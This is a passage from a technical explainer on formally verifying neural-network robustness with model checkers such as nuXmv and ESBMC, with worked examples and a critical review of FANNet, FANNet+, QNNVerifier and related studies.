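*QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) uses the same elements with the software model checker ESBMC: a nondeterministic float for each input, assume statements for the box, and an assert that the expected class has the higher score. The function names above come from SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) presents 912 test programs in the SV-COMP format, from single activation functions to whole networks.

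An assume statement discards every run in which its condition is false, so a mistake in the condition can easily make the proof meaningless. If we swapped the two bounds and wrote `x1 >= 0.6f && x1 <= 0.4f`, no run would remain, and the checker would report that the assertion always holds. One precaution is to replace the assertion with `assert(0)` and run the checker once. If it reports no violation, the assume statements have excluded every run.

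The constants 0.4f and 0.6f are the 32-bit numbers nearest to 0.4 and 0.6, and both are slightly too large. Each coordinate in the program's box can therefore take every 32-bit value in the intended interval, plus one just above 0.6. This gives about five million values per coordinate and about 25 trillion inputs in total.

Song and colleagues add further assume statements to speed up the search. Another program, Frama-C, first calculates an interval for each neuron, and the assume statements restrict the checker to these intervals. The intervals must be wide enough to allow for rounding. In the example square, the maximum of ReLU(u − 1.01) is 0.19 in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit arithmetic gives about 0.19000006 at the corner (0.6, 0.6). An assume statement with the limit 0.19f would therefore silently remove that corner from the search.

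The nuXmv model and the C program therefore express slightly different claims, one about exact real numbers and the other about 32-bit floats. Manino and colleagues show the difference with SoftSign, an activation function that divides x by |x| + 1. SoftSign never decreases over the real numbers as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic, raising the input from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994.

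### What a counterexample contains, and how to replay it

The example network is not robust at ε = 0.1, so both versions should produce a counterexample. For the state-transition model, this is a trace, which lists the value of every variable at each step. One possible trace is:

| Step | d1 | d2 | class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/40 | 1/40 | none |
| 1 | 1/40 | 1/40 | class_b |

For the C program, a counterexample lists the values of x1 and x2 and the assignments that follow from them, ending with the negative margin. The useful part is the pair of perturbations. The published code for Naseer and colleagues' tool, *Optimized SMT-based model checking for trained DNN analysis*, saves only these noise vectors to a file.

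Replaying the counterexample means adding the perturbation to the centre, which here gives (0.525, 0.525), and running the original network on that point with the deployed system's software and number format. If the class changes, the counterexample is valid even if the checker or the translation has bugs.

A known counterexample does not always cause a violation when it is replayed in C code. Manino and colleagues translated networks into C from a competition for neural network verifiers, which reason about real numbers, and replayed the known counterexamples for 208 violated properties. For two of these properties, none of the counterexamples (five for one, six for the other) caused a violation in the C code, and the researchers dropped both from their benchmark.

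We can reproduce such a failure by hand at (0.515, 0.515), where the exact scores tie. The nuXmv model assigns ties to class B, so it may return this point as a counterexample. In 32-bit arithmetic, u − 1.01 comes out as 0.01999998 instead of 0.02, so the score of B is 0.999999 and the network outputs A. Solvers often return such boundary points, so it is sensible to request another counterexample with a clearly negative margin, such as −0.1 or less, before concluding that the translation is wrong.

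Naseer and colleagues collect many counterexamples by adding each one they find to the property as an exception and running the checker again. With real-valued inputs, each exception would have to cover a small region around the counterexample rather than just that point, because the next counterexample could otherwise be arbitrarily close to it.

A verdict of "robust" comes with no counterexample to replay, so replaying exposes false alarms but not false proofs. Software verifiers make both kinds of mistake on network code. Across the 912 programs, the eight verifiers that Manino and colleagues tested gave a correct verdict 11 per cent of the time on average, an incorrect one 3 per cent of the time, and no verdict on the rest. About a fifth of the verdicts they gave were therefore wrong.

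### Counting the states

The simplest state-transition model lists every permitted perturbation separately. Naseer and colleagues used this form in their first tool, FANNet. With n possible perturbations and C classes, the model has one starting state plus one state for each combination of a perturbation and a class, for a total of 1 + nC states.

This count excludes the hidden layers. A more detailed model would have a state for each stage of the calculation, but the property concerns only the output class, which is still unknown at these stages. Naseer and colleagues therefore use jump transitions, which skip from the first of a run of states with identical labels to the last. Skipping these states cannot change whether "globally, the class is correct" is true, but it could change the truth of a formula with the operator X, which depends on the number of steps.

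Take a network with two inputs and two classes, and let each input either stay as it is or receive a fixed amount of noise. There are 2 × 2 = 4 perturbations, so the model has 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 states. For the example network with noise of 0 or 0.025, they are the starting state and the eight combinations in this table:

| Perturbation | u | Score of B | State with class A | State with class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
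| (0, 0) | 1.000 | 0 | reachable | unreachable |
| (0.025, 0) | 1.025 | 0.75 | reachable | unreachable |
| (0, 0.025) | 1.025 | 0.75 | reachable | unreachable |
| (0.025, 0.025) | 1.050 | 2 | unreachable | reachable |

A trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so each perturbation leads to only one of its two states. Five of the nine states are reachable, including the starting state. The network is robust to these four perturbations exactly when no reachable state has class B. The last row shows a reachable state with class B, so the network is not robust to them.

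Naseer and colleagues also count nC(nC + 1) transitions, or 72 here. Eight lead out of the starting state, and the other 64 connect each of the eight remaining states to itself and the other seven, so the noise can change from step to step. If we freeze the noise, as in the nuXmv code, each of the eight states leads only to itself, and 16 transitions remain.

The formula is linear in n, but n grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a 784-pixel image with binary noise, n is 2^784, or about 10^236.

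If the noise is treated as an unknown, the number of states and transitions no longer depends on n. Naseer and colleagues do this in their second tool, FANNet+, and merge all states that have the same class, which leaves 1 + C states and C(C + 1) transitions for C classes. Two classes give six transitions and three states, which correspond to the three values of `class` in the nuXmv code. With more classes, we can merge all the wrong ones into a single "misclassified" state and still need only three states. The problem is still hard, because a solver now has to reason about all the perturbations inside one formula.

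### Why limiting the number of steps is harmless

Bounded model checking searches only runs of up to k steps, so in many systems it can miss a fault that first appears at step k + 1. For a feedforward network, a large enough k covers every reachable state, because the network performs the same fixed number of steps for every input. The example model gives its answer after one step and then repeats it forever, so k = 1 is enough. If we modelled each layer as a separate step, a network with L layers would need k = L.

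The tool may not draw this conclusion itself. A bounded search that finds nothing shows only that no counterexample exists within k steps, and Cavada and colleagues warn that such methods are in general incomplete for models with infinitely many states. We can supply the missing argument by hand, as above, or use k-induction to try to prove that k correct steps in a row always lead to another correct one.

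In a C program, the bound applies to loops. Code for a 784-pixel network typically computes each weighted sum in a loop of 784 iterations. If the checker follows the loop for only 100 iterations, it may leave out most of the image. Software model checkers can guard against this with an unwinding assertion, a check that fails if any run needs more iterations than the bound allows.

Even with a correct translation and a sufficient bound, a proof can fail to cover the whole ball because the model includes only some of the inputs, as in the table of four perturbations, or uses arithmetic different from the deployed network's.

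The encoded arithmetic can differ from the original network's by more than a rounding error in the seventh digit. Song and colleagues replace activation functions such as the sigmoid with look-up tables accurate to within 0.002. Their tool can also check a network in fixed-point arithmetic, where every number has a set number of binary digits after the point. If we round the constants of the example network to four such digits, 1.01 becomes 1, while 1.05 and 1.09 both become 1.0625. The tent then rises to 0.0625 and stays there, so the network outputs class B for every u from 1.0625 upwards. At (0.5625, 0.5625), the original network outputs A and the rounded one outputs B. A verdict on the rounded network is useful if that version is going into the device, but we can infer little from it about the original.

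### Recurrent networks and controllers

A recurrent network feeds its own output back in as part of its next input. Manino and colleagues include small recurrent networks, called Hopfield networks, that restore the signs in a partly corrupted list of numbers. These run for one to four steps on lists of 4 to 64 numbers. Copying out the steps one after another turns a four-step network into an ordinary feedforward one, which a bounded search can cover completely. The result does not cover a fifth step, and no fixed bound is enough for a network that reads sentences of any length.

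A feedforward network can also run inside a loop. Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, in *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, describe a Segway robot balanced partly by a network with two inputs and one output. In every cycle, the network's output affects the motors, which affect what the sensors measure in the next cycle. Checking whether the network's answer is stable across a box of inputs still involves only a single pass, but the robot must stay upright for any number of cycles, and searching the first hundred does not prove that it will. The "globally" operator therefore matters much more here than in the example model, where it covers only one answer.

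### Other formal models

*Model checking deep neural networks* (2025), a review article, lists twelve approaches, five of which turn the network into a finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols in sequence and moves between a fixed set of states. Three of those five deal with recurrent networks, which suit automata because they also read their input in sequence. Binary decision diagrams suit networks whose weights and signals take only the values 1 and −1. Such a network is a function of yes-or-no inputs, which the diagram represents as a branching chart that tests one input at a time. Markov decision processes add probabilities to the transitions, for networks that choose actions in an uncertain environment. Attala and colleagues use a process algebra, a language for describing programs that run side by side and exchange messages. Each neuron becomes a small group of processes that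 receive values from the previous layer, weight and add them, apply the ReLU and send on the result. The model hides the messages between layers from the rest of the robot's software, leaving only the network's inputs, outputs and shutdown signal visible.

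## What does a model checker find by trying input values one by one?

An enumerated search finds every counterexample among the inputs it tries, but its result covers only those inputs. Suppose the noise on each coordinate of the example network's input can be any whole percentage from −20 to 20. Around (0.5, 0.5), this gives 41 values per coordinate, spaced 0.005 apart, and 41 × 41 = 1,681 inputs. The network outputs class B on 217 of them. To find how much noise the network tolerates, we can lower the limit one percentage point at a time until no counterexample remains. There is at least one counterexample at every limit from 20 down to 4 per cent. At 3 per cent, the only doubtful input is the corner (0.515, 0.515), where the scores tie. This agrees with the robustness radius of 0.015, which is 3 per cent of 0.5.

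### A leukaemia classifier

*FANNet* (Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) applies this procedure to a network that distinguishes two types of leukaemia, lymphoblastic (ALL) and myeloid (AML). The data contain 7,129 genetic measurements for each of 72 samples. A feature-selection method picked the five most significant genes. The researchers trained the network on 38 samples and tested it on the other 34. It classified all the training samples and 32 of the test samples correctly.

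The network has 20 hidden neurons and two outputs. The paper gives it six input nodes but mentions only five genes. The sixth node may be a constant that supplies the biases, as is common in network diagrams. In 2023, Naseer and colleagues reported 141 parameters, which matches a network with five inputs, 20 hidden neurons and one output. With two outputs, it would have 162. The counts below assume that only the five genes receive noise.

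The analysis goes as follows:

1. Translate the network into the language of nuXmv and confirm that, without noise, the model gives the known labels.
2. Take one correctly classified test sample and choose a large noise range.
3. Let the checker pick a percentage for each gene, add the noise, and compare the output with the true label.
4. If a counterexample exists, reduce the range and check again. Stop when none remains.
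5. Repeat for the other samples.

The checker found no counterexample for any of the 32 correctly classified test samples with noise of up to ±11 per cent. Naseer and colleagues call this an estimated tolerance and state that it assumes whole-number percentages. There are 23 whole numbers from −11 to 11, so each sample has 23^5 = 6,436,343 whole-number perturbations, or about 206 million across the 32 samples. The result does not cover fractional percentages, such as 10.5 per cent noise on one gene.

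Most samples tolerated far more than 11 per cent. In the per-sample results that Naseer and colleagues published later, three of the 32 samples had a counterexample at ±20 per cent, five at ±30 and eight at ±40. The reported tolerance is therefore that of the most fragile sample. If new patients come from the same population as these 32, the next correctly classified one has about a 1 in 33 chance of being more fragile than all of them.

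We don't need a model checker for a list of this length, because a simple loop over it gives the same guarantee. One run of the network takes about 140 multiplications, so all 6.4 million runs for one sample take about 900 million, which a laptop can do in about a second.

Naseer and colleagues compared FANNet with exhaustive testing in MATLAB on this network. FANNet was significantly slower, but its time and memory use grew more slowly as the noise range widened. They take this as a sign that model checking has the advantage on larger networks. The memory comparison is less convincing than the time comparison, because their MATLAB test built a table of every noise combination before it started. A loop that generated each combination as needed would use almost no memory, though its running time would still grow in proportion to the number of combinations.

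### What relative noise covers

FANNet's noise is a percentage of each input's value, so the sides of the box can differ in length. If we divide every coordinate by its value at the centre, the box becomes an L-infinity ball around (1, …, 1). Its radius p is the noise limit as a fraction, such as 0.11 for 11 per cent.

In the original units, the largest L-infinity ball around the centre that fits inside the box has radius p times the smallest |x0_i|. If two genes have the values 2 and 200, noise of 11 per cent changes the first by up to 0.22 and the second by up to 22. A proof covering all real values in this box would establish local robustness only up to ε = 0.22.

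The rescaling fails if a coordinate is zero, because relative noise never changes a zero. In an image, for example, it would leave every black pixel black. In the example network, 2 per cent noise around the centre (1, 0) varies x1 from 0.98 to 1.02 but leaves x2 at 0, so u never exceeds 1.02 and the network outputs class A for every input in this range. The L-infinity ball of radius 0.02 around the same centre also contains (1.02, 0.02), where u = 1.04 and the network outputs class B.

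The result also depends on where the measurement scale has its zero. Ten per cent of 20 °C is 2 degrees, but ten per cent of the same temperature in kelvin is about 29 degrees. A tolerance of ±11 per cent therefore means little unless we know the units, and we can't compare two networks with different inputs by this number alone.

In her doctoral thesis, *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks*, Naseer (2024) argues that relative noise is the more realistic model. Most verification work adds noise after normalisation, the step that rescales raw measurements before they enter the network. Real noise affects the raw measurements, so she adds it there, in proportion to their size. This suits an instrument whose error grows with the reading, but is less suitable for one with a fixed error, which does not shrink near zero.

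Adding noise before normalisation changes the box that the network receives. If normalisation subtracts a mean μ and divides by a spread σ, raw noise of p·x0 becomes p·x0/σ. With a spread of 100, noise of 11 per cent becomes 1.1 for a gene with a typical value of 1,000, but only 0.11 for a gene with a typical value of 100.

### What the counterexamples suggest about bias and sensitivity

Naseer and colleagues looked mainly for what the counterexamples have in common. They found that noise made the network misclassify AML samples more often than ALL samples. About 70 per cent of the training samples were ALL, and the researchers concluded that this imbalance biased the network towards that class.

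In 2023, Naseer and colleagues repeated the analysis on a network that predicts heart disease, whose training data are more balanced (55 to 45 per cent), and found a moderate bias. This fits their explanation, but the two networks also differ in many other ways. Retraining the leukaemia network on equal numbers of both types would be a better test. Relative noise could also cause part of the difference, because samples with higher gene values get larger boxes.

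In the 2019 experiment, no counterexample had positive noise on the fifth input, so the network seemed insensitive to increases in that gene's value. When the faster FANNet+ collected many more counterexamples, with noise of up to 40 per cent, a few had positive noise on that input. The 2019 result came from a short list of counterexamples, which could not rule out others of this kind.

To settle this question with a model checker, we restrict the fifth input to positive noise, let the other genes vary as before, and check the property again. If the search covers every remaining combination and finds no counterexample, then no counterexample among the listed values has positive noise on that input. The 2019 paper defines sensitivity by testing an input in isolation, which we can do by setting the noise on the other genes to zero. With whole percentages from −40 to 40, that leaves 81 values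 to try.

### Why the states multiply

Each extra input multiplies the number of perturbations by the number of values that input can take. With 23 values per gene, a sixth gene would raise the count from 6.4 million to 148 million. Perturbing all 7,129 genes in the original data would give a count with 9,708 digits.

A finer step also increases the number of perturbations. Moving from whole to half percentages gives 45 values per gene instead of 23, and about 185 million perturbations for five genes. Steps of a tenth of a per cent give over 500 billion. The formula 1 + nC from the previous section then gives more than a trillion states for two classes. Model-checking researchers call this growth "state explosion".

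Naseer and colleagues measured the effect on the heart-disease network, which has three hidden layers and 622 parameters. Each patient has 13 attributes. The researchers added noise only to the four continuous attributes because noise is less likely to affect the discrete ones.

| Noise range | Values per input | Perturbations | States | Average time with FANNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1% | 3 | 81 | 163 | 430 s |
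| ±2% | 5 | 625 | 1,251 | 13,770 s |
| ±10% | 21 | 194,481 | 388,963 | 87,800 s |

The time in the last row is more than 24 hours for one patient. FANNet+, whose symbolic model has three states regardless of the range, took between 3 and 15 seconds on average for the same three ranges.

This network was much more fragile than the leukaemia network. Of the 36 test patients it classified correctly, five had a counterexample at ±2 per cent, eight at ±5 and thirteen at ±10. Naseer and colleagues put its tolerance below 1 per cent. For each network, both tools gave the same tolerance.

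The number of states does not fully explain the running times. At ±1 per cent, FANNet took 430 seconds to check 81 perturbations, more than five seconds each. One pass through a network with 622 parameters should take a tiny fraction of a second, so most of the time must have gone into something other than running the network.

FANNet probably did not run the perturbations one by one. In 2019, Naseer and colleagues described nuXmv as a symbolic model checker based on an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. They chose it because the state space could grow exponentially. In 2023, they described FANNet as explicit-state model checking, in which the checker stores and visits states individually, and contrasted it with the symbolic FANNet+. But both tools use nuXmv, so "explicit" seems to refer to how FANNet's model represents noise,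 with a separate state for each combination, rather than how nuXmv searches that model.

FANNet checks only a list of whole percentages, so its verdict applies to the same inputs whether a solver searches the list symbolically or a loop tries each value. The symbolic search may be faster or slower than the loop, but neither can find a counterexample at 10.5 per cent.

The claimed speed-up of up to 8,000 times comes from these robustness checks, apparently those on the leukaemia network, where the average time fell from about 2.4 hours to less than a second. For the heart-disease network at ±10 per cent, the figures above give a speed-up of nearly 6,000 times. The faster checks also yielded more counterexamples. In five minutes, FANNet collected between 15 and 117, depending on the noise range, and FANNet+ collected between 100 and 2,181.

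### Two ways to sample a large input domain

Some properties cover many more inputs than the neighbourhood of one sample. For example, ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system from the second section, has safety properties that give a range for each of the five inputs and restrict what the network may output anywhere in those ranges. FANNet could not check these properties within 24 hours. Naseer and colleagues note that symbolic inputs do not solve this problem, because adding the bounds of a large domain to the property can make the property too large for the checker. FANNet+ therefore offers two ways to check only part of the domain.

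The simpler method, coarse-grain verification, samples each input at regular intervals. Naseer and colleagues recommend it when violations fill a large part of the domain, and warn that it may miss rare ones. It can also miss common violations if they fall between the sampled values. With a step of 0.1, the example square has nine grid points, where u is 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2. The network outputs class A at all nine, although 15 per cent of the square belongs to class B.

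The other method, random input segmentation, samples some inputs and leaves the rest free:

1. Divide the range of each input into equal segments.
2. Choose one input to stay free, so that the checker considers its whole range.
3. For every combination of segments of the other inputs, draw a random value from each segment and hold it constant.
4. Run the model checker. Stop if it finds a violation, and otherwise go on to the next combination.
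5. Repeat with a different free input.

The method also works with more than one free input, and the individual checks can run in parallel because none depends on another.

In the example square, suppose x1 stays free and we draw x2 at random between 0.4 and 0.6. The sum u can then reach x2 + 0.6, which exceeds 1.03 whenever x2 is above 0.43. A single check therefore has an 85 per cent chance of finding the error, compared with 15 per cent for one random point. If we split the range of x2 into two segments, the check with x2 between 0.5 and 0.6 always finds the error.

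Each check covers a whole line through the box instead of a single point, which helps most when the error region is long and thin, as it is here. A small, compact region is harder to hit. Suppose the network has five inputs and fails only in a region one tenth as wide as the domain in every direction. A line with one free input crosses that region only if the random values of the other four inputs all fall within it, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000 if they are drawn from the full ranges.

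Naseer and colleagues call the random method sound because it checks only inputs from the original domain, so any violation it finds is real. In this reference, soundness concerns the opposite verdict, "robust". If the random method finds no violation, that result covers only the lines it checked, not the rest of the domain. Their tool never reports that a property holds, only that it found no counterexample.

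### The ACAS Xu results

Naseer and colleagues checked four safety properties on all 45 ACAS Xu networks. Properties 1 and 2 concern a distant, much slower aircraft. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold, and property 2 requires that it not be the highest score. Properties 3 and 4 concern a nearby aircraft straight ahead. ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so these properties require that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score.

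Regular sampling took a few seconds per check and found no violations. Naseer and colleagues attribute this to violations occupying too little of the domain, but their step sizes are also very large. For property 4, the distance can vary by 300 but the step is 1,000, and the other aircraft's speed can vary by 100 but the step is 400, so the grid contains at most one value of each. For property 2, the other aircraft's speed can be at most 60, and the step is 500.

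The step listed for property 3 is 10⁻⁹ for every input. At that step, the distance alone would have 300 billion values, far too many to try in a few seconds, so the listed step is probably a misprint.

Random segmentation did much better. The table shows the counts of its results over the 45 networks, with a two-hour limit per property and network. If any of the smaller checks ran out of time, the whole property counted as timed out.

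| Property | Violation found | No violation found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| 2 | 34 | 0 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 40 |
| 4 | 4 | 31 | 10 |

For property 2, FANNet+ found violations in 34 networks where the regular grid had found none. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built for ReLU networks, found violations in the same 34 networks and in six more on which FANNet+ timed out.

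In the 33 cases where the random method finished without finding a violation, both Reluplex and its successor Marabou proved that the property holds. Finding no counterexample was a good sign that the property held in these cases, but we know this only because the other two tools could prove it.

The results conflicted in one case, property 4 on one network, where FANNet+ reported a violation and both Reluplex and Marabou reported that none exists. Naseer and colleagues say they confirmed the counterexample with Marabou's Python interface, and conclude that FANNet+ was right. The input they print is (1600, 3, 0, 1100, 720). However, they define property 4 to apply only when the second input, an angle, is between −0.06 and 0.06, and the printed value is 3.

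The printed input therefore does not violate the property, whatever the network outputs for it. It may contain a typo, or the check may have confirmed the output but not that the input was in range. Anyone replaying a counterexample should check both. Until someone finds an input within the stated ranges that violates the property, there is no good reason to prefer the FANNet+ verdict over the other two.

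Naseer and colleagues also claim that FANNet+ handles networks with about 80 times more parameters than FANNet. The ACAS Xu networks do have 13,305 parameters each, but FANNet+ checked only samples of their inputs. The largest network whose robustness it checked without such sampling was the heart-disease classifier, which has 622 parameters, about four times as many as the leukaemia network.

### What the thesis changed

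The 2019 paper used the network's prediction to define robustness and the true label to define noise tolerance. In her thesis, Naseer defines robustness only for inputs that the network classifies correctly without noise, so the true-label and predicted-label definitions agree.

Since trained networks rarely satisfy a robustness property everywhere, she also argues that measuring how often they violate it is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict. She extends FANNet+ to calculate probabilities, and when an exact answer is infeasible to compute, she presents QuanDA, a tool that samples inputs on a graphics processor. QuanDA reports a confidence interval with each estimate, which random segmentation does not provide when it finds no counterexample.

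## What changes when the checker treats the inputs as unknowns?

A symbolic search does not run the network on particular inputs. It lists the conditions that a counterexample would have to meet and asks a solver whether any input meets all of them. For the example network, the conditions are:

- The input is in the box: 0.4 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.6 and 0.4 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.6.
- The layers compute as written: u = x1 + x2, h1 = ReLU(u − 1.01), h2 = ReLU(u − 1.05), h3 = ReLU(u − 1.09), and m = 1 − k·(h1 − 2·h2 + h3).
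- The margin is negative: m < 0.

These conditions, joined by "and", make one formula. If the solver finds values that satisfy it, the values of x1 and x2 are a counterexample. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such values exist, and the network is robust for every value that x1 and x2 can take. That covers every point of the square if x1 and x2 are real numbers, but only the points where both are whole percentages if they are restricted to those.

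The last condition also determines whether a tie counts as a violation. With k = 50 and ε = 0.015, no input has m < 0, but (0.515, 0.515) has m = 0. To count ties as violations, we replace m < 0 with m ≤ 0.

### Bounding each neuron

With k = 20 instead of 50, class B never wins, and the network is robust at every radius. A solver has to derive this from the formula.

Interval arithmetic is the method that needs the least computation. In the square, u runs from 0.8 to 1.2, so h1 lies between 0 and 0.19, h2 between 0 and 0.15, and h3 between 0 and 0.11. These intervals allow h1 − 2·h2 + h3 to be at most 0.19 − 0 + 0.11 = 0.30, so the margin is at least 1 − 20 × 0.30 = −5. This lower bound does not prove robustness, because it is negative, and it does not give a counterexample, because no input produces a margin of −5. Such an input would need h1 = 0.19, which requires u = 1.2, and h2 = 0,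 which requires u to be at most 1.05.

Interval arithmetic does better on small balls. At ε = 0.02, u is at most 1.04, so h1 is at most 0.03, the other two neurons output zero, and the margin is at least 0.4. For this network, interval arithmetic alone proves robustness at any radius below 0.03.

Interval bounds can also simplify a problem that they can't solve. At ε = 0.04, they give a lower bound of −0.4 on the margin, which is too weak to prove robustness, but they also show that u never exceeds 1.08. The third neuron is therefore always off, so the checker can delete it from the formula before calling the solver.

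### Splitting into cases

Splitting the range of u at 1.01, 1.05 and 1.09 fixes the state of every ReLU within each piece. The table gives the results for k = 20.

| Range of u | Bound on the margin from intervals | Exact smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.01 to 1.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.05 to 1.09 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1.09 to 1.2 | −3.4 | 1 |

Even after the split, intervals fail on the last two pieces because they let h1, h2 and h3 vary independently. The solver must also use the fact that all three depend on the same u. Between 1.05 and 1.09, for example, h1 − 2·h2 = (u − 1.01) − 2·(u − 1.05) = 1.09 − u. This is at most 0.04, so the margin is at least 0.2. On the last piece, the same kind of simplification gives a margin of exactly 1. The smallest margin over the whole square is therefore 0.2, and the formula is unsatisfiable.

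Another option is to keep using intervals and cut the range of u into smaller pieces. Ten pieces are enough here, but the number can grow very quickly when there are many inputs.

An SMT solver usually divides this work between two parts. One part sets each neuron to on or off, and the other checks whether the resulting arithmetic constraints have a solution. If they don't, the second part reports which choices conflict, and the first never tries that combination again. In the example, the second neuron can't be on while the first is off, because u would have to be above 1.05 and at most 1.01. Likewise, the third can't be on while the second is off. These two conflicts rule out four of the eight combinations, leaving the four rows of the table.

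With k = 50, the same split produces a counterexample in the second or third piece. The solver may return (0.6, 0.45), where u = 1.05 and the margin is −1. This point is 0.1 from the centre, although the network misclassifies some points just over 0.015 away. The solver stops at the first counterexample it finds, so the distance to that point is only an upper bound on the robustness radius.

The size of the error region doesn't affect the number of cases the solver must check. With k = 25.01, the score of B exceeds 1 only on a strip that covers about 1/8,300 of the square. A thousand random points would probably miss the strip, but the solver still has only four cases to check.

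### Merging states that differ only in noise

FANNet+ merges all states with the same class, so it needs only 1 + C states for C classes, while FANNet needs 1 + nC for n perturbations. Naseer and colleagues state the rule behind this as a conjecture: if two states follow from the same state and then repeat forever, we can merge them exactly when they have the same label.

Such a merger is safe because the label records the class but not the noise. A run through either of two states labelled A gives the same sequence of labels, with no answer at first and then A forever. The robustness property refers only to these labels, so merging the two states can't change whether it holds.

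In the example with four perturbations, merging turns the nine states into three. The one remaining state with class B is reachable if any permitted perturbation leads to class B. Whether such a perturbation exists is the question we started with, and the solver has to answer it by reasoning about the neurons before we can draw the small diagram correctly.

The count of three also understates the size of the model. Strictly speaking, a state in the nuXmv code includes the values of d1 and d2 as well as the class, so the model has infinitely many states. These states no longer appear in the diagram, but the formula still has to cover them.

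The work in an enumerated search depends on the number of noise values, while the work in a symbolic search depends mainly on how many neurons can be either on or off within the box. The leukaemia network has five inputs and 20 hidden neurons in one layer. With whole percentages up to 40 in either direction, each sample has 81^5, or about 3.5 billion, perturbations. The 20 neurons have about a million on-off combinations, but most of these are impossible because 20 flat boundaries cut a five-dimensional space into at most 21,700 pieces. Using steps of a half or a tenth of a percent increases the number of perturbations but does not change this limit.

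Naseer and colleagues acknowledge that adding the noise bounds makes the property harder to check, and they attribute the trouble with large input domains to the property's length. I doubt that length is the main problem. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so its bounds take ten inequalities whether the ranges are wide or narrow. Wide ranges leave more of the network's 300 ReLUs undecided, which seems a likelier reason for the long running times.

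### Early studies with ESBMC

Before FANNet+, a group in Brazil and Manchester applied symbolic search to neural networks with the software model checker ESBMC. Their studies from 2019 to 2021 are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what computing resources the method needed in practice.

Sena, Bessa and colleagues (2019), in *Incremental Bounded Model Checking of Artificial Neural Networks in CUDA*, checked a network that recognises vowels in 5 × 5 pixel images. The network ran on graphics processors and called two Nvidia libraries. The researchers replaced these with simplified versions that ESBMC could analyse, and compared them with the originals on test data. A verdict therefore applies to the simplified versions, and the network may behave differently on a graphics processor, which may, for example, add the same numbers in a different order and so round differently.

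ESBMC builds its formula from the program in three steps:

1. It unrolls the loops up to some limit.
2. It gives a variable a new name each time the program assigns to it, so that `sum = sum + w*x` becomes the equation sum2 = sum1 + w·x.
3. It adds the conditions from the assume statements and the negation of the assertion.

If the solver finds no violation but some run needs more loop iterations, ESBMC raises the limit and starts again.

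In the 2019 paper, ESBMC represents each number as a row of bits, and each addition or multiplication as operations on those bits. This captures rounding and overflow, but it makes the formula much harder to solve than one about real numbers. The 14 runs listed in the paper took between 1 and 63 hours, averaging about 19. The abstract reports 28 adversarial examples, twice the number of runs listed.

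A year later, Sena, Alves and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks*, added interval analysis and carried out 21 runs on a vowel network. They describe its layers as having 10, 4 and 5 neurons, but the neuron values they print fit layers of 5, 4 and 5. Each number had 64 bits, so the 25 pixels alone contributed 1,600 unknown bits. Runs averaged about 47 hours, and the longest that finished took more than five days.

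ESBMC found a counterexample in 18 of the 21 cases (85.7 per cent), which the abstract reports as success in "85.8%" of cases. It ran out of time in the other three and did not prove robustness in any of the 21 cases.

The 21 runs also contain less information than their number suggests, because they cover only four images at various radii, and for each image only the smallest radius with a counterexample matters.

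| Image | Runs | Smallest radius with a counterexample | Time for that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.3 | 77 hours |
| E | 4 | 0.5 | 83 hours |
| O | 4 | 0.5 | 4 hours |
| U | 5 | 0.3 | 7 hours |

These are Euclidean (L2) radii. A counterexample within an L2 distance of 0.3 changes no pixel by more than 0.3, so the network is not robust at A or U in an L-infinity ball with ε = 0.3. But a proof of robustness at an L2 radius of 0.5 would have covered the L-infinity ball only up to ε = 0.1, because with 25 pixels the corners of that ball are at an L2 distance of 5ε from its centre.

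Some of the radii are too large for a useful test. Sena and colleagues give the distance between the clean images of A and O as 2.449, but one of their runs uses a radius of 2.5 around O. That ball contains the clean A, so any network that correctly recognises both letters must fail. The 2019 study also used radii of 2.5 and 3.5 around O.

The property checked is also weaker than local robustness. It counts an image as misclassified only if the correct class scores below a threshold and another class reaches it. If the threshold were 0.5 and the network scored an image of A as 0.6 for A and 0.9 for E, the network would output E, but the checker would not report an error. All 18 counterexamples are real changes of class by the usual definition, but a result of "no violation" would not have proved that the class stays the same.

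### What interval analysis and slicing added

Interval analysis made almost no difference to the search for counterexamples in 2020. At a radius of 0.3 around A, ESBMC took 4,649 minutes with it and 4,651 without it. One run finished only with interval analysis, and another only without it. The shape of the ball may be part of the reason. An L-infinity ball directly gives an interval for each pixel, whereas a Euclidean ball limits the sum of the squared changes, from which a simple interval analysis may not get useful bounds.

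It helped more in a separate check of how fully a set of fixed images exercises the neurons, where it cut the running time by 29 to 46 per cent. The times Sena and colleagues list show a speed-up of less than a factor of two, although they describe it as an order of magnitude.

In *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, the group (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021) combined interval analysis with slicing and expression simplification to simplify the program further before it reaches the solver. Slicing removes every statement that can't affect the assertion. In a fully connected network, nearly every neuron affects every score, so slicing can remove little until interval analysis has found neurons that are always off. In the example network with ε = 0.02, h2 and h3 become the constant zero, so slicing can remove the lines that compute them.

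Sena and colleagues report results for 52 test cases and say they could verify networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour. A year earlier, verifying a network with fewer than 20 neurons had taken days. They found that the running time depended mainly on the number of nonlinear functions in the network rather than on its architecture.

The same group packaged these methods as QNNVerifier. Song and colleagues tested it on a three-layer network that classifies iris flowers, a four-layer network that recognises characters, and a network from ACAS Xu. They say the last has six layers of 300 neurons each, but the ACAS Xu networks have 300 hidden neurons in total, or 50 per layer.

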